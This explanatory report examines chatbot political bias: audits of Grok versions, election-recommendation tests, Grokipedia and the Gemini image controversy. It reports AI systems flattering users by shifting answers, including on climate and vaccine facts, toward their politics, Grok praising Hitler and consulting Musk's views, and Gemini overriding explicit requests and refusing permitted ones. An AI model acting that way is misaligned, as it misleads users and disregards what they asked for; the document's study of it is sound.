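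Grok's exact position is also uncertain because the paper gives two other overall scores for it, −22.7 and −17.84, and doesn't reconcile them. The −17.84 follows from the paper's averages for the ten traits. Those averages also show that part of the score reflects Grok's manner more than its policies. "Moral certainty" counts as right-wing, and Grok scored 17.87 on it, against 10.04 for Anthropic's Claude. "Nuanced pragmatism" counts as left-wing, and Claude scored much higher than Grok on it. These two traits make up about a third of the gap between the models. A blunt chatbot would therefore score further right than a cautious one even if they agreed on every policy.

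Grok opposed a $25 minimum wage, as did Claude, and a carbon tax, as did DeepSeek. All eight models supported letting speakers with extreme views give a talk. Grok stood further right than the others on most traits, but it scored low on deference to authority, a trait the benchmark counts as right-wing.

Grok 4.1 was one of the three judges, along with models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The judges agreed closely, so its inclusion probably made little difference. A more basic problem is that a model's answers in a role-play may reflect the character's views. *PoliticsBench* supports the claim that Grok stood to the right of its rivals in 2026, but it didn't test an earlier Grok in the same way, so it can't show how far Grok had moved.

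### Whom Grok answers

An average can also hide how a chatbot treats different people. A chatbot that refuses every question about abortion, one that always gives a balanced answer, and one that tells both liberals and conservatives what they want to hear can all average out to the centre. Timoneda designed an audit to distinguish between these behaviours.

It consisted of 7,500 conversations with six systems: Grok 4.3, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Google's Gemma 4, and models from Mistral and DeepSeek. In most conversations, a scripted user revealed a political view over several messages, then asked a question such as whether abortion should be legal, and pressed twice for a direct answer. Only the user's views varied between scripts on the same topic. Two AI judges recorded whether each reply took a position and, if so, scored that position. On abortion, the scale ran from 0 (illegal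 in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases).

Grok 4.3 took no position in 85% of its replies on abortion. When it did take one, its answers averaged 0.07 for strongly conservative users, almost a total ban, and 4.05 for strongly liberal users, slightly on the restrictive side of the middle. GPT-5.5 answered 93% of the time. Its answers also shifted with the user's politics but were more liberal overall, averaging 4.82 for strong conservatives and 8.40 for strong liberals.

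Grok even argued with strongly liberal users while they were still explaining their views. By their last statement before the question, its replies averaged 3.49. Grok adapted to users more than any other system did when the question was whether pineapple belongs on pizza, so its disagreement with liberals was specific to the subject.

The scripted users' views on abortion also affected Grok's answers about guns. After the abortion questions, the users asked whether people should have free access to guns. Among the replies in which Grok took a position, it gave a plain "yes" in 35% of those to strongly anti-abortion users and in none of those to users who supported abortion rights. This result depends partly on how the judges scored one-word answers, and the overall trend wasn't statistically significant when only one judge's scores were used.

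Grok also shifted towards users' views on questions of fact. On climate change, it scored 9.64 out of 10 for agreement with the scientific consensus when the user had revealed no views, but its answers to strong sceptics averaged 6.78. Most of those answers accepted that humans cause climate change but played down its seriousness, and roughly a quarter of its answers to sceptics sided with them outright. On vaccine safety, its answers to moderate sceptics averaged only 3.71, although a single judge scored the vaccine answers. GPT-5.5's and Claude's answers hardly changed on either subject.

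All six systems consistently condemned Nazism. Among the scripted users who revealed a view of the Nazi period, half were mildly sympathetic to it and half were neutral. Grok's answers to both groups scored a full 10 for condemnation, even under pressure. This is reassuring after July 2025, but the test didn't recreate that month's conditions. The sympathetic script was deliberately mild, the conversations were private, and Grok wasn't reading a hostile thread on X or following an instruction to match its tone.

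### Grok 3 and Grok 4.3

Timoneda ran the same abortion script on Grok 3 in February 2026 and on Grok 4.3 that July. Grok 3 predates Grok 4, which launched in July 2025, so the comparison covers both the 2025 retuning and a year of later changes. The table shows how often each version took a position, as a share of 150 replies, and the average of those positions.

| User | Grok 3 answered | Grok 3 position | Grok 4.3 answered | Grok 4.3 position |
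|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly liberal | 23% | 9.2 | 29% | 4.4 |
| Moderately liberal | 29% | 5.1 | 15% | 5.1 |
| Undecided | 0% | none | 7% | 3.3 |
| Moderately conservative | 13% | 1.9 | 33% | 3.6 |
| Strongly conservative | 1% | 0.0 | 16% | 0.8 |

Grok 3 answered liberals more often than conservatives, and it more or less agreed with people at both ends of the political spectrum. Grok 4.3 answered conservatives far more often and still agreed with them, but it stopped agreeing with strong liberals. The shift to the right wasn't uniform, because Grok 4.3 answered moderate conservatives much more often than Grok 3 did, but its answers to them were less conservative.

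If each refusal counts as a 5, the average falls from 5.10 to 4.72, which looks trivial. Among only the replies that took a position, it falls from about 5.7 to 3.6. Neither average shows that Grok would have stopped siding with a strong liberal and started answering a strong conservative.

Some of these averages are based on few answers. Grok 3 took a position only twice with strong conservatives. The drop from 9.2 to 4.4 for strong liberals is better supported, with 34 answers from Grok 3 and 44 from Grok 4.3. A single AI judge scored the whole comparison.

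### Nearly 500 elections

In October 2026, shortly before the US midterm elections, the research and design studio Convovo asked two newer models, Grok 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, whom to vote for in 479 races for Congress and governor. The team, led by Cornell University professor Tapan Parikh, asked each model about each race three times, with web search switched on. They told the models to name one candidate and not to "hedge, waffle, or list both sides".

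TechCrunch reported that Grok recommended Republicans in 92% of its answers and GPT recommended Democrats in 97%. The Taiwanese journalist 林 (Lin, 2026) examined Convovo's public data in *AI也有政黨傾向* and found that these percentages leave out refusals and other candidates. The table gives the underlying counts.

| Answer | Grok 4.7 | GPT-6.1 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Republican | 952 | 29 |
| Democrat | 86 | 1,082 |
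| Refused | 375 | 313 |
| Other | 24 | 13 |
| Total | 1,437 | 1,437 |

Grok recommended a Republican in 66% of all its answers, and GPT recommended a Democrat in 75%. The headline of IBTimes UK's *Grok Picks Republicans in 92% of US Election Races* (2026) overstates the result, because Grok often refused to choose. When the models did choose, they agreed in fewer than 10% of races, according to Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026). GPT chose the Democrat in 57 of 67 heavily Republican districts, and Grok chose the Republican in 47 of 72 heavily Democratic ones.

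These figures show how consistent each preference is, not how strong it is. A model that only slightly favours Democrats on almost every ballot will choose them almost every time if it has to name someone. Two models quite close to the centre, but on opposite sides of it, could produce the same split.

Web search seems to have mattered more for Grok than for GPT. Grok's results included a Christian conservative voter guide in 39% of answers, posts or pages from X in 41%, and the site of the conservative group Turning Point Action in 23%, alongside nonpartisan sites. GPT relied heavily on Wikipedia, Reddit and news from Axios and the Associated Press. Grok's searches concentrated on immigration, taxes, crime and energy, while GPT was more likely to look up healthcare and abortion. GPT sometimes searched only for the Democrat. Grok more often looked up both candidates, and was more likely to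 recommend the Democrat if the Republican was involved in a scandal.

At TechCrunch's request, Parikh repeated 30 of the races with search turned off and the candidates' names supplied. GPT chose the Democrat in 24, chose the Republican in one, and declined to choose in the other five. Grok refused in 27 and chose the Democrat in the other three. Convovo later extended this test to all 479 races, asking about each race three times. Lin found that Grok refused all three times in 441 races, and GPT did so in 43.

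Parikh concluded that GPT's preference is "in the weights", the numbers a model learns in training, while Grok's depends on its "search pattern". The conclusion about GPT is well supported, but the one about Grok is less certain, because a refusal doesn't reveal what preference a model would express if it answered. Grok also chose its own search terms, so a lean learned in training could have led it to look up crime instead of healthcare. And when the researchers turned search off, they also supplied the candidates' names and parties, so the test changed two things at once.

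Each request to Grok also carried about 1,240 tokens, or pieces of words, that the researchers hadn't written and couldn't see or remove. Parikh said they were potentially "hidden instructions". They could include political guidance, or just directions for using the search tool.

OpenAI objected that Convovo had tested the developer interface with a prompt that demanded a recommendation, which "doesn't reflect the experience people have" with ChatGPT. The consumer apps for both models did refuse the same question. The objection is good if the issue is what most people see, though Parikh said he later got the apps to make similar recommendations with simple prompts. The objection is weaker if the issue is which way the model leans, since other companies build products on the same interface. Grok's owner, by then called SpaceXAI, didn't respond to TechCrunch before publication.

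No one had put these questions to an earlier Grok, so the Convovo study shows Grok 4.7's political positions but not how they developed. Still, the version without political prompts that The New York Times had tested a year earlier gave answers close to ChatGPT's, and it seems very unlikely that it would have produced the Convovo results.

### Grok as an encyclopedia writer

In October 2025 xAI also launched Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by Grok, as a less biased alternative to Wikipedia. *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* (Koch and Posztos, 2026) compared the biographies of 1,614 American politicians on both sites, using software that estimates whether a sentence's writer supports conservatives or liberals. Grokipedia's version read as more conservative than Wikipedia's for about nine in ten Republicans and about half of Democrats. Its apparent leaning followed politicians'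 voting records about twice as steeply, so the most conservative politicians got more conservative biographies than on Wikipedia and the most liberal got more liberal ones. Republicans whose races Musk's political group had spent money on got no measurable extra help. The software can't always distinguish taking a side from describing it, but the pattern suggests that Grok writes about each politician somewhat as a supporter would. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (Vlahos, Bied and De Bie, 2026) had four AI models judge the neutrality of 1,394 pairs of articles about government members from around the world. They rated 39% of Grokipedia's articles as biased, compared with 29.7% of Wikipedia's. Grokipedia particularly favoured politicians on the economic right, and Wikipedia favoured socially liberal ones. All four judges, including Grok, rated Grokipedia as less neutral, though Grok did so by the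 smallest margin.

### Which change moved Grok?

Grok's political behaviour clearly changed, but xAI could have changed it through the prompt, through training, or by adjusting how Grok searches and which sources it relies on. Only The New York Times tested one of these, the prompt, separately. Its results are good evidence that xAI's prompts could shift the public X bot's answers in July 2025, but they don't explain why later models behave differently through the developer interface, where that bot's published prompt presumably doesn't apply.

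The difference between Grok 3 and Grok 4.3 looks more like an effect of training, since the researcher used identical scripts and added no political instructions. But if Grok 4.7 receives hidden text with every request, Grok 4.3 may have received some too, and that text could have included instructions about politics. It is therefore unclear whether xAI changed the model or only its input.

It's also unclear how much of the change xAI intended. The direction matches what Musk had publicly asked for, so pure coincidence is unlikely. But models can shift politically between versions without any announced aim to do so, as OpenAI's did between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. xAI also had no obvious reason to want some of the changes in Grok, such as more left-wing answers on abortion in July 2025 or less reliable answers on vaccines when it talks to a sceptic.

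To separate these causes, researchers would need to ask successive models the same questions, with and without the hidden text, and with and without search. Timoneda could compare two versions only because the February answers had been saved. xAI no longer lets outsiders query Grok 3, so they can't test what changed.

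## Why were both corrections seen as developers imposing their values?

Google and xAI both described their failures as accidents, and they were probably right about the worst outputs. Google had nothing to gain from pictures of Black soldiers in Nazi uniform, nor xAI from a chatbot that praised Hitler. But critics also objected to the corrections themselves, which were deliberate. Each company had decided that its model leaned the wrong way and had pushed it in another direction, and people who disliked that direction saw the company's politics in the result.

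### What people said about Google

Musk took Gemini's pictures as a sign that Google and the rest of liberal Silicon Valley put political correctness first, according to Lee (2025), in *Elon Musk's Chatbot Can Be 'Non-Woke' Or Truthful, Not Both*. Solana made the charge in more detail in *Google's AI Is an Anti-White Lunatic*. He had assumed the screenshots were fake until he got similar pictures himself. From his own and others' requests, he inferred that Gemini redrew white groups as mixed, in both modern and historical scenes, but left traditionally Black, Asian or Native American groups unchanged. It also refused requests for white people. Solana reasoned that Google would have varied every group if it had only wanted variety, so he thought the rule was probably about white people rather than diversity.

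Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, at first accused Google only of timidity, saying it had distorted history because it feared bad press. He changed his mind when users moved on to Gemini's written answers. Gemini wouldn't help promote meat, and it wouldn't say whether Hitler had done more harm than the repeal of net neutrality rules for internet providers. Thompson reasoned that a timid company would have avoided opinions, but these answers had a consistent point of view. He blamed Google's culture, arguing that years of dominating search had persuaded the company that it had a duty to tell users what to believe. He wanted the people responsible removed, including the chief executive, Sundar Pichai.

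Thompson's examples don't all support his second explanation. Gemini's refusal to promote meat suggests a viewpoint, but refusing to condemn Hitler is more like avoiding judgments, which is closer to his first explanation, timidity. Users had also picked out the most outrageous answers. Zvi Mowshowitz, who collected many of them, thought Gemini's politics were probably less extreme overall than the collection suggested.

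The New York Times' *Should We Fear the Woke A.I.?* (2024) used "woke A.I." as a technical description of such results, not as an insult. Mind Matters (2024) quoted a former Google researcher who called the model "just a reflection of the people who trained it". From the New World's *Google Gemini's Woke Catechism* tried to use Google's paper on Gemini to prove that the results were intentional. A technical paper can show that Google trained its model towards chosen values, but every company that writes instructions for raters does that, and it doesn't prove that Google chose to draw Asian Vikings.

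Google said it had wanted Gemini to show a range of people in everyday scenes and had overlooked requests where a range was wrong. Margaret Mitchell accepted much of this in an article for Time, but she didn't think it excused the company. Google's team had foreseen that the model would show too many white people in neutral or flattering roles, and she thought it had got that part "largely right". But it hadn't worked through how people would use the feature, and historical pictures were an obvious use. She guessed that the staff who were good at this kind of foresight had too little power. Google had fired Mitchell after she helped write a report on the risks of language models, so she had her own reasons to fault its management. Her point about foresight doesn't depend on those reasons, because a few test requests would have exposed the problem.

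Mowshowitz also accepted the aim. He agreed that pictures of dog walkers should vary, and that image models draw the most common version of a subject too often. But he condemned Google for ignoring context and overriding users' explicit requests.

Thao Phan, who had co-written the 2022 critique of DALL·E 2, was more dismissive of the political charge. In the Australian Academy of the Humanities' *Black Nazis, Asian Vikings & the white paranoia that haunts generative AI*, she blamed "brittle" techniques that companies use because retraining is often impractical, and described talk of a woke conspiracy as paranoia. Brittleness explains why Gemini got the soldiers wrong, but not why Google wanted to add ethnicities to people's requests, which was a large part of what Solana objected to.

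Solana and Mitchell disagreed less about the facts than their articles suggest. Both believed that Google had deliberately built something to make the people in its pictures less white, which Mitchell considered a sensible precaution and Solana considered dogma. Google did intend the correction, but it probably didn't intend the pictures of soldiers that resulted, and much of the argument did not distinguish between the two.

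### What people said about xAI

The Anti-Defamation League, a Jewish advocacy group, criticized Grok's posts but not xAI's motives. It called the posts "irresponsible, dangerous and antisemitic" and warned that they would encourage the antisemitism already surging on X, DW reported. It asked xAI and other developers of language models to avoid producing such material.

Other critics focused mainly on motives. In Techdirt's *Twitter Is Dead, X Is Elon's Personal Propaganda Platform* (2025), Mike Masnick wrote that Grok 4's searches for Musk's opinions were the most revealing part of the affair, more so than the antisemitic posts. He called the chatbot "artificial ideology with a very human puppet master". He also pointed to the user complaint that had prompted Musk's remark about the difficulty of avoiding both "mechahitler" and a left-wing caricature. The user was annoyed that Grok accepted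 that human activity drives climate change, that the police officer Derek Chauvin killed George Floyd, and that right-wing extremists commit more political violence than left-wing groups. Masnick considered all three claims accurate and concluded that Musk was treating accuracy as a left-wing bias.

The exchange is better evidence for Masnick's case than the searches are, because Grok 4 probably looked up Musk's views without being told to. In the exchange, Musk himself was describing his attempts to change Grok's politics, in reply to a complaint about facts.

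The Decoder attributed the public Grok's slant to "deliberate editorial choices", because a version without xAI's political instructions gave more neutral answers. FlowingData (2025) complained that Musk's "fixes" kept matching his own opinions. These conclusions are reasonable for Grok's answers on taxes or gender, but the test behind them didn't cover praise of Hitler. Some people extended the charge to that praise anyway. In a post quoted in *No Grok No*, James Medlock called the episode a success for alignment (the effort to make AI do what its makers want) "given Elon's posts". Members of Congress asked in a letter, published by Senator Hickenlooper's office, whether xAI planned any version of Grok for which antisemitic comments would be "a feature rather than a bug".

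Musk and his supporters thought that left-wing writers had already put their values into Grok's training text, and that xAI was removing this bias rather than adding its own. When the psychologist Jordan Peterson complained that Grok gave him "woke" answers, Musk replied that it had learned from an internet "overrun with woke nonsense", and Peterson added that academic texts were just as bad.

Lee, writing a month before the July posts, answered that a model trained on good research will accept climate science and the effectiveness of vaccines because they are true, and that correcting it would mean making it "feign ignorance". His argument is strong for vaccines. It is weaker for solutions to climate change, many of which he says will sound like the Green New Deal, a left-wing American programme, because choosing among them also depends on what people value.

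Some conservatives thought xAI's corrections hadn't worked. Marjorie Taylor Greene, then a Republican congresswoman, called Grok "left leaning" after it suggested that some people might not consider her a good Christian. Meanwhile, one xAI worker had told Business Insider that the general idea seemed to be to train "the MAGA version of ChatGPT".

xAI's own explanation for the posts of 8 July was faulty code. Musk added that a "system prompt regression" had let people manipulate Grok, PC Gamer reported. Like Google, xAI apologised for the result without giving up the aim. It still wanted a chatbot that would make politically incorrect claims, and it soon restored the line that told Grok to do so.

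### What made the corrections look deliberate

Critics of both companies looked for five similar signs of intent, though neither case has all of them: a written instruction they could quote, concealment, a push in one direction, disregard for what the user had asked, and a match with the maker's known politics.

The instruction about politically incorrect claims did xAI the most damage because it was easy to quote. Journalists could print it next to Grok's praise of Hitler, as Czopek did in the summary at the top of her article, and readers could conclude that one had caused the other. The dates suggest that this instruction wasn't the main cause. xAI instead blamed old instructions that were no less political. They told Grok to be "maximally based", where "based" is slang for being true to oneself and, on the far right, for defying "woke" opinion.

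The February 2025 line that shielded Musk and Trump from accusations of spreading misinformation had already looked incriminating. VentureBeat reported that critics objected that it protected two men's reputations while Grok seemed willing to discuss how to make weapons of mass destruction.

Google's critics had less to quote. One user had extracted Gemini's instructions in early February, but most people were inferring them from the pictures. Solana admitted that he didn't know how Google had built the system, but he was certain about the company's motives.

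Concealment explains the reaction to Gemini well, because users saw no sign that their requests had been changed before they reached the image model. Solana wanted companies to disclose every prompt they secretly add to a user's. Concealment explains the reaction to Grok poorly, because xAI had been publishing Grok's prompts since May 2025. Willison had watched Grok 4 search for Musk's views in its visible reasoning, though Masnick wrote that it did so "quietly" and cited a security researcher who thought it had tried to hide this. The old instructions were the one real gap in xAI's openness. Otherwise, that openness mostly helped the company's critics, who no longer had to guess what it had told Grok to do.

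Solana's claim that Gemini pushed in only one direction is based on users' screenshots, and nobody tested it systematically before Google paused the feature. An ordinary diversity rule could have produced some of the pattern. OpenAI's early rule applied only to prompts that didn't mention race, and a similar rule would alter "Founding Fathers" but not "Zulu warriors". Such a rule wouldn't explain why Gemini refused to draw white people on request. Those refusals are the best evidence of unequal treatment, although Google described them as a separate fault.

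Grok's answers had moved both left and right in The New York Times' test. But people remember single answers better than averages, and some of Grok's were very partisan. In early July it told a user that electing more Democrats would be "detrimental" and cited the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. When the user asked the same about Republicans, it said electing them wasn't inherently bad. Mowshowitz couldn't tell whether xAI had steered Grok towards such sources or Grok had just found one and relied on it too heavily.

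Gemini clearly disregarded what users had asked for. Nate Silver, the election forecaster, wrote that requests for groups such as Vikings or hockey players were "the base case, not an edge case", and that Gemini was "behaving exactly as instructed". Lee later wrote almost the same about Grok, which in May 2025 had expressed scepticism that the Nazis murdered six million Jews. xAI called this a "programming error", but Lee thought Grok was "behaving exactly as prompted", because its instructions were not to defer to mainstream authority.

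Both remarks infer intent from the results. But badly worded instructions usually fail because a system follows them exactly and produces something the people who wrote them never imagined. Silver and Lee were right that the companies should have foreseen the results, but failing to do so was careless and doesn't show that the companies intended them.

The accusation of overruling users fits Grok's irrelevant remarks about South Africa in May 2025 better than its posts that July, since Musk complained that Grok had obeyed users too readily in July.

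Grok's correction matched its maker's politics more closely than Gemini's did, because Musk kept announcing how he wanted Grok's answers to change. Google had no owner who did this, and Thompson relied on a leaked video of a staff meeting in which executives expressed dismay at the 2016 election. When the video leaked in 2018, Google said that nothing at the meeting suggested that politics influenced its products. The video shows how some executives felt, but it is weak evidence of what engineers put into an image generator more than seven years after the meeting.

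Even Grok did not fully match Musk's views. Quiroz-Gutierrez noted on 8 July that it was unclear whether Musk was driving the changes. Some of Grok's answers had moved away from his views. Grok matched him most closely when it searched for his opinions, but those searches were probably unintended.

Users also treated the chatbots' own words as admissions by their developers. Grok wrote on 8 July that "Elon's recent tweaks just dialed down the woke filters", according to Good Morning America. Gizmodo reported another reply, about why some Trump supporters were unhappy with Grok's answers, in which it wrote that xAI "tried to train me to appeal to the right". But a model has no record of its developer's meetings. Grok reads X posts, where people were already making this accusation, so it may have just been repeating them.

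### Why DALL·E 2 and Meta's Imagine caused less anger

If these features explain the anger, other corrections with the same features should have caused similar anger. OpenAI's use of hidden words in 2022 is a good test.

| Feature | Gemini, 2024 | Grok, July 2025 | DALL·E 2, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction to quote | A user extracted one; Google published none | Yes, in xAI's published prompt | Only the added words, painted on signs |
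| Concealment | Yes | Little, apart from the old instructions | OpenAI announced the aim but hid the method |
| Push in one direction | Largely, on users' evidence | On some questions | Yes, away from the white default |
| Disregard for the request | Often | Sometimes | Less: it changed prompts that left race or gender open |
| Match with the maker's politics | Loose | Close | Not a prominent complaint |

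OpenAI hid its method much as Google later did, but Offert and Phan mainly objected that it had corrected too little, so concealment alone evidently doesn't cause an outcry. It may have helped that OpenAI had announced its aim, and that most users hadn't specified a race, so the results didn't contradict their requests.

Meta's image generator, Imagine, also drew racially diverse Founding Fathers, but its historical errors caused no comparable uproar. Meta is one of the few companies on Google's scale, so Ars Technica's suggested explanation in OpenAI's case, that the company was small at the time, is incomplete. Conservatives also already had a grievance against Meta, which had banned Trump from Facebook in 2021. The comparison is rough because nobody seems to have counted the complaints in each case, but the consequences for Google were larger. It withdrew pictures of people for six months,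 and a prominent technology analyst called for its chief executive to go.

Timing may explain part of the difference, since the press was already covering Google. People's reliance on Google to look things up probably mattered too, because it makes a false picture from the company look worse. Thompson judged Gemini against Google's stated mission to organise the world's information. Critics could also point to Gemini's refusals and written answers, which made the false pictures look like part of a pattern.

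Solana recommended OpenAI and Midjourney to disappointed users, although OpenAI had been adding hidden words to prompts long before Gemini could generate images. But he also said that no AI company deserved trust while it kept its training data and hidden prompts secret.

### How people judged the answers without knowing who made them

Most people who condemned Gemini or Grok knew which company had made it. Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall withheld the models' names from participants in a study released in May 2025, two months before Grok's antisemitic posts. They put 30 political questions, on subjects such as school vouchers and the death penalty, to 24 models from eight companies, then showed Americans pairs of answers and asked which way the answers leaned. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) reports 180,126 judgments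 from 10,007 people, or 18 each.

*Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) reports that people thought nearly all the models leaned left on 18 of the 30 questions. Republicans saw a left-wing slant in the models of all eight companies, and Democrats saw one in the models of seven companies. OpenAI's models had the strongest perceived slant, four times as strong as Google's. xAI's had the second strongest, among both Democrats and Republicans. Google's had the weakest, and people's average ratings of them were statistically indistinguishable from neutral.

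This is nearly the opposite of what the companies' reputations would suggest. Lucas Hansen of CivAI told Quiroz-Gutierrez that Grok had always been further right than other chatbots, but people who couldn't see its name placed it well to the left. The study doesn't disprove the 2024 charges against Google, because it tested written answers, not pictures, and Google had had more than a year to make changes by then.

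The result partly supports Musk, since xAI's models did look left-wing to ordinary readers before the July retuning. But it doesn't show that anyone had put the slant there. In Fox Business' *AI bias leans left in most instances, study finds*, the researchers said they had measured how users perceive the models and had not tried to assess companies' motivations. A correct answer can also sound partisan, so a perceived slant isn't always an error. The researchers limited this problem by choosing questions that depend mostly on values, and Hall acknowledged that on some matters facts or principles should outweigh people's perceptions.

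The researchers also tried their own correction, an instruction to take a neutral stance. The models then used more words such as "complex" and "balance", and people, especially Republicans, saw less slant. Users also trusted the neutral answers more. Like xAI's instruction, this one was short and written to offset a left-wing skew, and people liked the results. But they saw only the answers, so the study can't show how they would have felt if a newspaper had printed the instruction under a headline about political bias.

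The same team produced the late-summer ratings that placed Grok furthest left, weeks after the uproar over its turn to the far right. Even Democrats saw a left-wing slant in three of the five major models, according to *AI's Political Architecture*. Democrats, Republicans and independents all gave their highest marks for quality to answers that people had rated as unslanted.

Grok's position had changed by the time of a larger study. In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked 7,434 Americans for their own positions on issues such as abortion and gun control, then had them rate answers without knowing which model had written them. People with liberal positions approved of answers from GPT, Gemini, Claude and Llama more than people with conservative positions did. Grok 4.1 had no overall lean, though it favoured the liberal side on some issues and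 the conservative side on others. Gemini's liberal lean doesn't necessarily contradict the earlier result, because this study tested newer models and measured approval rather than perceived slant.

The researchers also had GPT write one-sided answers and balanced ones that gave each side a short paragraph. On average, approval of the balanced answers differed by less than 5% between the two sides. Approval was higher for answers that took people's own side, but by less than 10%. So most people don't seem to need a chatbot to agree with them, and a company that corrects a political skew needn't expect to anger half the country.

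People respond differently to a model when they know or suspect its politics. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) reports an experiment in which warning people about a chatbot's political bias before they talked to it made it less persuasive. Republicans read that models like ChatGPT had learned from a great deal of left-leaning journalism and academic writing, while Democrats read that the same kind of model had learned from right-leaning cable news and posts on X. Both warnings described an inherited skew and did not accuse any company of acting on purpose.

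## Does correcting a skew impose more than leaving it alone?

Critics who accuse Google and xAI of imposing views by correcting a skew assume that the companies would have imposed less by leaving their models alone. That seems right if nobody is responsible for an inherited skew, but less obviously so when a company has trained the model itself, knows about the skew and releases the product anyway.

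### A correction has an author

Many people think it is worse to push someone into a river than to fail to pull them out. Philosophers call this the distinction between doing and allowing harm, and it provides the simplest argument against corrections. Google chose to have Gemini vary the race of dog walkers, but as far as anyone knows, nobody there chose the original skew toward white ones.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* sets out several defences of the distinction between doing harm and allowing it. Philippa Foot held that someone does harm by starting the sequence of events that leads to it, or by keeping that sequence going when it would have stopped, and allows harm by merely failing to stop the sequence. Warren Quinn argued that doing harm needs a stronger justification than allowing it, because our rights against interference are stronger than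 our rights to help. Fiona Woollard connected the distinction to imposition, in which one person's needs or behaviour intrude on what properly belongs to another.

Woollard's idea fits prompt rewriting quite well. A request belongs to the user, so a company that secretly changes it intrudes more than one that passes it on to an imperfect image model. The idea fits Grok's system prompt less well, because xAI was instructing its own chatbot and did not change the user's words.

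Frances Kamm thinks a bystander must not turn a runaway trolley away from five people if it would then kill five others. If she is right, a developer shouldn't replace a left-wing lean with an equally strong right-wing one, because some users would be worse off and nothing would improve overall.

But a developer, unlike a bystander, has had a large part in the harm, since it chose the data and trained the model. Jonathan Bennett argued that being able to prevent a harm is nothing like having had no part in it. The encyclopedia describes a closer case, in which a woman puts poison in a teapot in the morning and can still warn the man who will drink from it that afternoon. Keeping quiet wouldn't be poisoning him a second time, but it would be more than failing to help a stranger. Intuitively, she must warn him even if she could save five strangers from drowning instead, but she may not reach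 him by running over an innocent person who is blocking the road.

Biased pictures are much less serious than poison, and nobody put the bias there on purpose. Still, the case suggests that a developer is more responsible than an outsider for its model's skew, and that this responsibility doesn't excuse every way of correcting it. People who defend the distinction can accept this and say that a company may correct its model, but needs a good reason if the correction wrongs someone the skew didn't wrong.

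### No option is neutral

A picture of a person has to show some skin colour, whether or not anyone has thought about which. Sunstein and Thaler (2003), in *Libertarian Paternalism Is Not An Oxymoron*, make a similar point about a cafeteria whose customers tend to take the food they see first. The director has to arrange the food somehow. She could do it to make customers better off, to make them as obese as possible, at random, or to match what she thinks they would choose on their own. Even the last option is less neutral than it sounds, because many customers have no settled preference until they see the counter.

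Sunstein and Thaler's main evidence comes from retirement savings, where initial enrolment rose from 49% to 86% when employers enrolled new workers unless they opted out. Workers were free to choose with or without automatic enrolment, but the default strongly affected what they did. Similarly, someone who asks Gemini for a picture of a dog walker may have no ethnicity in mind, and either the inherited skew or a correction will supply one.

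Critics reply that deliberate influence is avoidable, even if some influence may not be. *In Defense of Intentionally Shaping People's Choices* (Pedersen, 2022) quotes Hausman and Welch's objection that "calculated shaping of choices still imposes the will of one agent on another". Pedersen answers that people who can't help contributing to others' choices may legitimately care what they contribute to. On this view, Google overrules nobody when it decides that it doesn't want its product to draw every doctor as a man.

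Ivanković and Moles (2025), in *The inevitability argument for choice architecture and the evidence-based view*, give a more direct reply. They imagine a cafeteria manager, Carolyn, who can predict how any arrangement of the food, including the current one, will affect her customers. A customer complains that she is manipulating him, and she loses her job. The remaining staff then accidentally recreate almost the same arrangement. James, her equally expert successor, sees what it will do and happily leaves it alone. Ivanković and Moles think the customer has no better complaint against Carolyn than against James. Once a manager can predict the effects of both changing the counter and leaving it alone, either choice gives her control, though customers can still object to what she promotes.

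Ivanković and Moles also describe Naïve Bill, who understands the effects of only one arrangement. Customers can fairly complain if he tries it out on them, because he could have refrained. In February 2024 Google was more like Bill than Carolyn. It knew that its model stereotyped people and had a fairly good idea how to vary its pictures of dog walkers, but it apparently didn't know what the same correction would do to pictures of historical figures. xAI was in a similar position, because nobody can reliably predict the effects of a new line in a system prompt without testing it. The argument that no option is neutral therefore protects only developers who have tested their corrections properly.

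Sunstein and Thaler also insist that people should generally be free to opt out. Gemini did not meet this condition when it refused to draw white people on request. Google also hid the added words, so users didn't know there was anything to opt out of.

### A hundred dog walkers

Suppose that 80% of the dog walkers in a model's training pictures are white. The number is invented, but a skew toward white people is common. Wei, Gulati and colleagues (2026) audited eight image generators in *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* and found that most of them overrepresented white people compared with the world's population. A developer that wants 100 pictures of dog walkers could match the racial mix of the training data, the US population or the world population, or give equal shares to seven racial groups.

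| Target | White people in 100 pictures | Sets of four with no white person | Error of the uncorrected model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | 80 | 0.2% | 0 |
| US population | 57 | 3% | 0.10 |
| World population | 11 | 63% | 0.95 |
| Equal shares for seven groups | 14 | 54% | 0.86 |

The US figure counts white people who aren't Hispanic and comes from Census Bureau statistics for 2024, which *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players* (2026) used in a test of whether language models can follow a given distribution. The world figure is a rough estimate. The last column uses a measure from Nizam and Davis (2026), in *Who Defines Fairness?*. For each group, they take the difference between its share of the pictures, p, and its share of the target, q. They then square the differences and add them up:

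$$\text{Error} = \sum_i (p_i - q_i)^2$$

With only two groups, white people and everyone else, the uncorrected model's error against the US population is

$$(0.80 - 0.575)^2 + (0.20 - 0.425)^2 \approx 0.10$$

Nobody can say how skewed the model is without first choosing a target, because the same pictures are perfect by one target and very biased by another.

Each target favours somebody. Copying the training data favours the people who appear most often in photographs online, and the developer decided which photographs to collect. Matching the US population treats the American mix of people as normal for users in Lagos and Tokyo. Matching the world's population produces a mix found on hardly any real street. Equal shares give small groups as many pictures as large ones, and the result depends on how the developer divides people up. Wei and colleagues combined Indian, Latino and Middle Eastern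 faces into one group because software and human raters both had trouble telling them apart. Equal shares for their four groups would mean 25 white dog walkers instead of 14.

The third column shows that a single screenshot can prove little. If a generator matched the world's population and chose each person independently, 63% of users who asked for four dog walkers would see no white people, and many of them might reasonably suspect prejudice. If it matched the racial mix of its training data instead, 41% would see only white people, though probably fewer of those users would notice.

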